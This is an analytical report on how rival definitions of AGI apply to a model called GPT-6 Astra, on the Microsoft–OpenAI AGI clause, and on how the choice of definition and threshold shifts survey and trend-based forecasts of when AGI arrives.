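ARC Prize supplied Astra's most impressive score but declined to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove this ability. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of life.

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition, replied that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. He acknowledged that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming, but said there was no evidence of the general competence that conventional definitions require. He also cited ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

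AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), published a week after the launch, checks Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's, none of which is generally accepted. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support calling Astra AGI. The society separates test results for Astra itself from estimates and results for earlier models, and it doesn't count a missing test as a failure.

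The society also refuses to credit Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and verify it. An assessor could count the proof as evidence of AGI when judging all of OpenAI's systems as one unit, but not when judging Astra alone.

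Some outsiders were more favourable. Diario TI reports that Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research company Forrester, classed Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" because of its learning, collaboration and tool-building. They conceded that its learning lasts only for a session and its collaboration is unreliable, and their category allows for close supervision. The label resembles level 2 in *Levels of AGI* but comes from Forrester's own scheme.

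Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint sets a high bar, because a colleague who could do only what Goertzel can do would still be generally intelligent.

### Six definitions applied to Astra

The table applies six definitions to Astra. Where Astra's results are missing, it uses those of an earlier model. The last two thresholds are reconstructions, because supporters of situated definitions rarely specify a threshold.

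| Definition | Threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-ability score | 100%, which means matching a well-educated adult on every ability | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; a score for Astra is missing | Cannot be decided |
| *Levels of AGI* | Level 2, "Competent": the median skilled adult on most tasks | GPT-5.4 matched or beat experts in 83% of GDPval comparisons; an agreed set of tasks is missing | Level 1 met, level 2 cannot be decided |
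| Efficiency of learning | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently | Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels; evidence on open-ended skills is missing | Cannot be decided |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating workflows; a comparison with people across the economy is missing | Not met |
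| Sustained work with shared context | Keeping up with a capable new employee in the same job for months | One user's complaint; a long comparison is missing | Cannot be decided |
| Membership in social practices | Other members hold the system answerable and let it help to set standards | OpenAI's president wants people to keep accountability | Not met |

Astra would probably fail the ten-ability definition, because a system fails if it loses a single point. GPT-5 lost all ten points for memory storage, and Forrester's analysts say that Astra's learning still does not last beyond a session. But the analysts were not scoring Astra on the ten-ability tests, and GPT-5's score can't be assumed to apply to a model released a year later. Brockman would accept written notes as a form of memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat such workarounds as a way of hiding the gap.

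The lowest level of *Levels of AGI* is the only threshold here that Astra clearly reaches, since much weaker language models were already "Emerging AGI" in about 2024. Level 2 matters more because, according to Aguilera Briones, it fits most earlier ideas of AGI. GPT-5.4's result on GDPval suggests that Astra might reach it, since GDPval compares models with experts, a higher standard than Level 2's median skilled adult. However, success on GDPval's self-contained tasks doesn't establish success on "most tasks".

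Whether Astra counts as AGI under ARC Prize's definition depends largely on what "efficiently" means. Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester, but far more energy. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain used about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a session of nine games, whereas the run in which Astra beat the human baseline cost $17,332. That price covers much more than electricity, but a gap would remain after any plausible adjustment for the other costs. Chollet's own definition leaves out energy but includes built-in knowledge, which outsiders can't measure in Astra. The definition also covers "any skill", including those that take people years to learn.

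Under OpenAI's charter, as Business Standard explains, a system has to be good at most kinds of valuable work and also do that work without a person directing every step. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor. An employer would still have to check the results closely, which makes it hard to call Astra "highly autonomous", as the definition requires.

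The charter's other condition is harder to assess. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks in real software, but that percentage alone does not show whether people would have done better. Economically valuable work also includes physical work. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That would be easier to meet than the charter's definition, which isn't limited to cognitive tasks and requires systems to outperform people.

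Brockman gives a hint about sustained work that points the other way from Patel's complaint about video editing. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models how the company does things, and he says a number of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better methods itself. If he is right, Astra needs less explanation than earlier models did. But this doesn't show that it can learn what nobody has explained, such as why a client dislikes a certain kind of report.

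There is also a little evidence about Astra's grasp of professional standards. Niko Grupen of Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, said that Astra approaches legal work as a discerning lawyer does, for example by pointing out unsupported assumptions. OpenAI published this praise in its own announcement, so it deserves limited weight. A lawyer also answers for her advice. Brockman told Stratechery that people should keep accountability, and that a company is responsible for what happens there. Under that arrangement, Astra assists members of a profession but isn't one itself, and greater ability alone wouldn't change that.

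These verdicts only partly support the idea that the two sides disagree because they use different definitions. Astra passes the lowest level of one scheme and fails two other definitions, so the choice of definition matters. But it is unclear whether Astra meets the remaining definitions, including the ones Brockman and Marcus favour, because nobody has published the necessary measurements.

Any argument for AGI based on ARC-AGI-3 now also applies to systems other than Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't specify the harness for these scores, though it uses the adapter score for GPT-6.

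Public claims had also changed by November, when Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and One Useful Thing's reviewer judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Smaller models' scores can depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### A framework for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones published his framework in June 2026, before Astra's release. He wanted to know whether each definition could settle a public claim of AGI, which is a different matter from whether it captures what intelligence really is. He chose an example of each of his five families and rated it low, partial or high on five criteria:

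- Testability: competent people could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
- Breadth: the definition requires ability in many areas, and nobody can narrow them after seeing the results.
- Autonomy: it says whether a system has to set its own goals.
- Comparison: it specifies which people or what standard the system has to match.
- Stability: results from different years remain comparable.

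| Family | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-ability score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

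He doesn't add the ratings together. He separately records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who can change the rules. He thinks a company's interest in the outcome makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, but doesn't make it wrong.

The ten-ability score and efficiency of learning get identical ratings under the framework, although they can lead to very different assessments of the same system. The framework therefore helps to rule out vague definitions but is no help in choosing between two precise ones.

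Aguilera Briones illustrates the framework with the argument from the first section, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument could succeed only under the performance family of definitions. He traces its appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which also appears in the ten-ability definition. That definition requires a system to match the adult on every ability, whereas the argument requires only many tasks, chosen by whoever makes the claim.

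He concludes that the public can't settle whether the claim is true until its supporters specify a definition, a group of people for comparison, a set of tasks and a rule for certifying success. The claims Brockman and Huang made in September 2026 were even vaguer, since they didn't name an educated adult as the standard.

The framework has serious limits, most of which Aguilera Briones acknowledges. He did all the scoring alone. He also constructed the performance definition himself as an ideal type, without specifying its tasks or its human comparison, so it was almost certain to get low ratings. A supporter who specified both in advance might get higher ratings for it. When he grouped the definitions differently, the result stayed the same, but he accepts that a regrouping by the same person isn't an independent check.

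His evidence about AI systems, from 2024 and 2025, is also out of date. It includes the 24% score from the ARC-AGI-2 competition. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6 at 95% on that benchmark, though not under the competition's rules. His ratings of the definitions don't depend on this evidence, but anyone applying the definitions to Astra would have to replace it.

### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when AGI arrived. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so a great deal of money could have depended on who decided that AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

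The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. The $100 billion profit threshold came from a 2023 agreement, whose details The Information reported in December 2024. The figure was the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, not an estimate of what a generally intelligent system could earn. If the investors had negotiated a different limit, the same system might have qualified earlier or later.

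Until October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. OpenAI (2025) then announced the terms that introduced the expert panel. Under them, AGI would have had three main consequences for Microsoft:

- It would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including exclusive access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.
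- It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
- The revenue-sharing agreement between the companies would end.

Microsoft would have kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models developed after AGI.

OpenAI would still have had to declare AGI before the panel could act. The announcement did not say who would choose the panel or what definition it would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they did not publish the definition.

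If these terms had still applied in September and OpenAI had formally declared that Astra was AGI, Microsoft's exclusive rights could have depended on which definition the panel used. A panel that accepted level 1 of *Levels of AGI* would have approved the declaration, while one that followed the charter would probably have rejected it. A panel using the ten-ability definition would first have had to test the model, and one using the reported profit definition would mainly have needed financial evidence.

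By then the companies had dropped the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI.

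According to these accounts, nobody now decides for the two companies whether AGI exists, and neither Microsoft's licence nor OpenAI's payments would change if AGI did exist. OpenAI's president could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era in September without putting the agreement in doubt.

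## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

The best way to measure how much a forecast date for AGI depends on the definition would be to give similar people different definitions at random and compare their answers. AI Impacts, a research group, has come close to doing this in its surveys of AI researchers.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at six leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", which would exist when they could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to ignore cases where being human is an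 advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116.

Taken literally, these dates make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks. An accountant, for example, checks invoices, prepares tax returns and advises clients. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. The chance that machines can do all occupations by 2047 should therefore be at least 50%. Yet the people who were asked about occupations gave only a 10% chance by 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116.

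The survey randomly assigned people to the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI. The 69-year gap is therefore an effect of the questions, but not necessarily of the definitions, because the questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving their forecast, those asked about occupations had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

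That last step could matter a lot. A requirement that covers "every" occupation depends entirely on the slowest one, and these respondents had just spent some time thinking about what the slowest one might be. Someone asked about "every task" may have pictured fairly typical tasks instead. (The most popular answers were computing and mathematical jobs, which now look like a poor choice.)

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. Besides the differences in wording, they suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have taken "automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines. The instruction about feasibility rules out the second reading, but the mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues' review describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents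 were told to consider only feasibility.

A supporter of a situated definition could explain the gap differently. An occupation may involve shared context and responsibility that don't appear in any list of tasks, so machines might master all the tasks long before they could do the job. If the respondents had this in mind, the gap is their estimate of how long machines will take to get from one to the other. But the survey had no question about their reasons, and a gap of more than 60 years had already appeared in 2016, before anyone had seen a language model fail at office work.

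The way people give their answers also changes the date. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. On the question about tasks, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition, so a 17-year difference can arise without changing it, and similar effects may account for some of the 69-year difference.

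The published date also depends on statistical choices made after the answers are in. Each respondent supplies only three points, so the researchers fit a smooth curve through them and then average the curves. The "median" in news reports is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and got 2073, with a very wide range around it, by pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. Pooling is reasonable if both groups were trying to date the same event, but if they had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

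AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. The table compares the last three surveys. Its last column divides the number of years from the survey year to the occupation date by the number of years to the task date.

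| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has almost halved since 2022, but only because both waits have become shorter. Respondents have consistently expected the occupations to take about four times as long as the tasks, which suggests that researchers are not coming to see the two questions as equivalent.

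The new survey is already dated because its respondents answered before GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra existed. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to. Some forecasts from the earlier survey now look too cautious. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. These problems with the surveys are reasons to doubt both dates, but they don't explain why the dates are so far apart.

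### Exact criteria on Metaculus

One way to avoid such confusion is to spell out what has to happen. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores users' predictions, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, each with detailed criteria. Both require a single, unified system to meet all the criteria, so a developer can't qualify by bundling together a separate program for each.

For the first "weakly general" AI, the system has to:

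- pass a Turing test of the type that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
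- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

For the "first general AI system", it has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or the equivalent, from ordinary written instructions when connected to suitable robotic equipment;
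- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Hendrycks and others created;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

In July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028, based on answers from about 1,800 people. The median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on answers from about 1,900.

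The 2028 forecast for weakly general AI, still two years away, may partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to test a system and report the results. GPT-4.5 passed a short Turing test in 2025, and language models have won gold medals in mathematics olympiads, which are far harder than the SAT. But the SAT criterion limits the training data, and a company that trains its models on much of the internet would struggle to show that they had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Someone also has to test one system on all four criteria and announce the result. Forecasters who think this won't happen for a while have good reason to name a later date, even if they think current models are capable enough.

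The model car requirement probably explains much of the four extra years for the "first general" system. Models were already close to meeting the written-test requirements in 2025, when the leading ones scored more than 82% on MMLU, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. Anyone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that general intelligence doesn't require a body would drop the car requirement, which might remove much of the difference between the two dates.

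Adding a requirement to a definition of AGI can only delay the forecast date or leave it unchanged, because a system must meet every requirement. Suppose there are four requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they depend on the same advances, it could be as high as 80%. A forecaster who thinks each requirement is likely to be met may therefore still think it unlikely that all of them will be. The forecast also depends on how closely progress in robotics follows progress in conversation, which isn't part of the definition.

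### The best professionals in every desk job

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The paper's definition of AGI is demanding, because it requires a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

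Compared with the Metaculus question, this definition drops the robotics requirement but raises the standard for everything else. An AI that was better than 90% of accountants, lawyers and architects would still fail if a good therapist could outperform it.

The panel's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050. The superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 2047.

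The condition makes the date earlier than it would otherwise be. A forecaster who gives those two answers thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and that half of this chance falls before 2050, so her chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% some years later. The AI Impacts and Metaculus dates have no such condition, so comparing them directly with 2050 makes the panel look less cautious than it is.

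Here are the main forecasts in order of date.

| What has to happen | Who answered, and when | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI | Users of the website, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus's criteria for the first general AI | Users of the website, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
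| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years, but the different definitions don't account for the whole range. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may be more optimistic than a panel that includes economists, and the field has changed a lot since December 2024. Only the two dates from the AI Impacts survey come from similar people asked at the same time. The panel's experts and superforecasters used the same definition and differed by three years, which suggests that who answers doesn't always matter much.

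A looser definition seems to go with earlier dates. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. About two thirds therefore put AGI no later than 2031. "A wide range" of tasks is a much easier standard to meet than "every" task. But the sample was small, and the researchers had seen nearly two more years of progress than those in the latest AI Impacts survey, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the wording.

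### Raising the threshold on one measure

Definitions also differ in how much they require on the same measure. METR's time horizon makes it easy to calculate how much a stricter requirement delays the forecast date. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take skilled people. It then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as they get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by the time people need, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a 16-hour task.

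METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated three years later. That is at least a 274-fold increase, or about eight doublings.

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the formula in the first section gives the time it will take to reach any threshold. Growing from 16 hours now to a working year of 2,000 hours, for example, would be a 125-fold increase, which takes log₂(125), or about seven, doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that is about 28 months. The table shows the times for other thresholds.

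| Threshold | Working hours | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 4 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years | 6,000 | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

These numbers illustrate how the formula works and are not a forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so even the starting point is uncertain. The table also extends the trend far beyond anything METR has tested, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to succeed half the time at a task the length of a career.

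When a measure grows exponentially, the choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast date. Tripling the threshold from one year to three delays the date by about six months if the measure doubles every four months, and by about eleven if it doubles every seven. Raising it from one year to a whole career, 40 times as long, adds less than two years at the faster rate. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the one-year threshold by 21 months, more than three times the delay from tripling the threshold at the faster rate.

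Both doubling times come from METR's data. The longer one fits the whole period METR had studied by early 2025, and the shorter one fits 2024 and 2025 alone. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that at the slower rate, AI would be able to do month-long projects by the end of the decade, but at the faster rate it would be able to do them by 2027. The forecasts of two people who agree on what counts as AGI could differ by that much because they fit the trend to different years.

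Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed his threshold in this way. He forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. He uses the time horizon as a guide, and in 2026 he cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder requires from three years to one. The table implies that this change alone would have brought his forecast date forward by about six months at the faster rate, or eleven at the slower one.

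Kokotajlo still defines an automated coder as one that can replace the whole programming staff, but he changed his mind about how long a horizon would be enough for that. Someone who still thinks it takes a three-year horizon disagrees with him about programming, whereas two people who define "AGI" differently may expect the same events.

### Changing to a different measure

Replacing one measure with another can delay the forecast date much more than changing the threshold, because the new measure may grow at a completely different rate. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks added 56 years to a forecast wait of 18 years, far more than any change of threshold in the table above. Aguilera Briones argues that the rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. For forecasting, this may be the most important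 thing about them.

Adoption shows why some measures take much longer to reach a threshold. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, according to Portfolio. Suppose AGI counts as having arrived only when that figure reaches 90%. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as they reach the last holdouts. A simple way to model this is to assume that the ratio of hours with AI to hours without it doubles at regular intervals.

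A share of 18% corresponds to odds of about 0.22 (18 to 82), and 90% corresponds to odds of 9, so going from one to the other takes about 5.4 doublings. If the odds double every two years, AI will assist with 90% of working hours in about 2041. If they double every five years, which isn't unusually slow for a technology that requires firms to reorganise, it will do so in about 2057. Even then, AI would be assisting workers rather than replacing them.

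A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect AI to do year-long programming tasks by 2028 and date AGI to the 2050s if she believed that models improve much faster than firms change. A colleague with the same beliefs who defined AGI by the programming tasks would date it nearly 30 years earlier.

Raising the threshold on a measure like this can also delay the forecast date by years. The share of working hours can't exceed 100%, so each further step becomes harder. Going from 90% to 99% means raising the odds from 9 to 99, which takes about 3.5 more doublings. That adds seven years if the odds double every two years and 17 if they double every five. Benchmark percentages have the same ceiling, and their last few points can also take longer than all the earlier progress.

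Raising the threshold in METR's data delays the forecast date only a little, because the time horizon has doubled steadily and has no upper limit. Forecasters who treat definitions as hardly mattering are usually thinking of a measure like this, while those who think definitions matter enormously tend to have jobs or the economy in mind.

### When a higher threshold costs years

Even when progress is measured by time horizon, a stricter requirement has a small effect on the forecast date only if the trend continues and a 50% success rate is good enough. Few employers would accept that rate. An accountant who got half her clients' tax returns wrong would soon lose business, although a programmer may be able to tolerate that rate if automated tests catch the failures and the model can try again.

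METR's curve can be used to estimate how much longer one would have to wait for greater reliability. On this curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. Suppose that factor is two. A model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, at odds of 1 to 1, then has odds of 2 to 1 on eight-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a given length, a model therefore needs a 50% horizon four times that length. The table shows the extra wait for a higher success rate.

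| Required success rate | Extra doublings | Extra wait if doubling takes 4 months | Extra wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 27 months | 46 months |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 40 months | 70 months |

Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% on year-long tasks roughly doubles the wait, which delays the date more than lengthening the tasks from a year to a career does. The calculation is probably optimistic for high success rates, since nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape there. A 99% success rate is also hard to verify, because a few faulty tasks in a benchmark would prevent even a perfect system from scoring that high.

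There is some direct evidence that reliability improves more slowly than time horizons have grown. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and just over 70% in summer 2025. If the trend continues, they expect a success rate between 88% and 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

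The odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in 15 months, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, the success rate would reach 90% in about 2029 but 99% only in about 2036. A definition of AGI that requires 99% reliability at office work would therefore be met about seven years later than one that requires 90%. This is a rough projection from two figures, and it concerns work of "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition sets.

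The difference between these tasks and METR's is another reason for caution. METR's are mostly programming tasks that a computer can score, and its developer trials showed in 2025 that models could do well on such tasks and still slow experienced programmers down. If the horizon for ordinary office work grows more slowly or started lower, the 28-month figure applies to little besides programming.

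How much a higher threshold delays the forecast date also depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down. The next table starts from the same 16 hours and a first doubling of four months, but each later doubling takes more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Wait for one year | Wait for three years | Cost of the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 21 months | 24 months | 3 months |
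| The same time | 28 months | 34 months | 6 months |
| 10% more time | 38 months | 50 months | 13 months |
| 25% more time | 60 months | 92 months | 32 months |

If progress speeds up, the choice of threshold hardly matters. In the top row, the horizon would pass every threshold, however high, within 40 months. Nobody should take that literally, but it shows why people who expect AI to speed up its own development often lose interest in exact definitions. But if each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, raising the threshold from one year to three delays the forecast date by 32 months, which is longer than the whole wait for a one-year horizon at a steady rate.

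There is evidence for an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though this is probably an overestimate. In August 2025, before these results, experts and superforecasters gave only an 8% to 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms) would triple by 2029.

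The main reason to expect a slowdown is the cost of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that companies probably can't keep increasing the amount they use for training at the current rate after 2030, when the largest chip clusters could cost about a trillion dollars. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year may start to fall.

That possibility could turn a small difference in thresholds into a large difference in dates. If the horizon doubled every seven months from March 2026, it would reach one year in April 2030 and three years in March 2031. If progress then slowed sharply at the end of 2030, someone who required one year would already have seen the threshold passed, while someone who required three could wait another decade.

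## Whether disagreement about timelines is disagreement about words

Those two forecasters could agree about every AI system anyone builds before 2040 and still date AGI ten years apart. Perhaps most disagreement about timelines is like theirs. The argument for this would run:

1. Forecasters who give very different dates for AGI are using different definitions.
2. If they all used the same definition, they would give similar dates.
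3. So their disagreement is verbal.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In the latest AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 56 years. The second premise is harder to establish because it concerns what people would say if they agreed on a definition, and they seldom do. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a philosophy paper, warns that anyone who calls a careful debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, since the charge implies that the participants have been wasting their time.

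### Banning the word

David Chalmers, who invented Otto and his notebook with Andy Clark, has a test for such cases. His *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. People who know all this can still argue about whether he goes round the squirrel, but they are only disagreeing about what "go round" means.

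The test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was about the word.

People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, whereas an argument about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left in it once people stop saying "planet".

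The test can fail for very basic words. If someone's only moral word were "good", they couldn't express a moral disagreement without it, but the disagreement might still be real. "AGI" isn't basic in this way, because people can talk about tasks, error rates and wages instead.

Chalmers suggests that once the parties have stated their definitions, they give each definition its own label. In the dispute over Agüera y Arcas's early date for AGI, AGI₁ could mean a system with broad abilities at any level of skill, and AGI₂ a system that matches the median skilled adult at most tasks. If Agüera y Arcas and a sceptic agree that the first language models were AGI₁ but not AGI₂, their dispute about the date was verbal.

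The dispute between Brockman and Marcus is only partly about the meaning of "AGI", since Brockman's prediction and Marcus's objection can both be stated without the term. Brockman's idea of AGI is vague, but his forecast about the tasks AI will soon do on a computer is much less so. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus regards language models as "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks the gains from making them larger have begun to fade.

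### Ten tasks and two charities

Stating a definition may not settle the whole dispute. The researchers in the Cybernews poll all had the same definition, yet some thought AGI already existed and others did not expect it within five years. Some of that disagreement may still be about words, because people could disagree about how "wide" a range of tasks the definition required.

When Marcus rejected the claims about Astra, he cited ten tasks from a bet with Brundage, which leaves less room for a dispute about words. The two agreed on the tasks in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They describe four as tasks one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people.

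- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write an engaging short biography or obituary without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Experts: write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- The most proficient people: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check.

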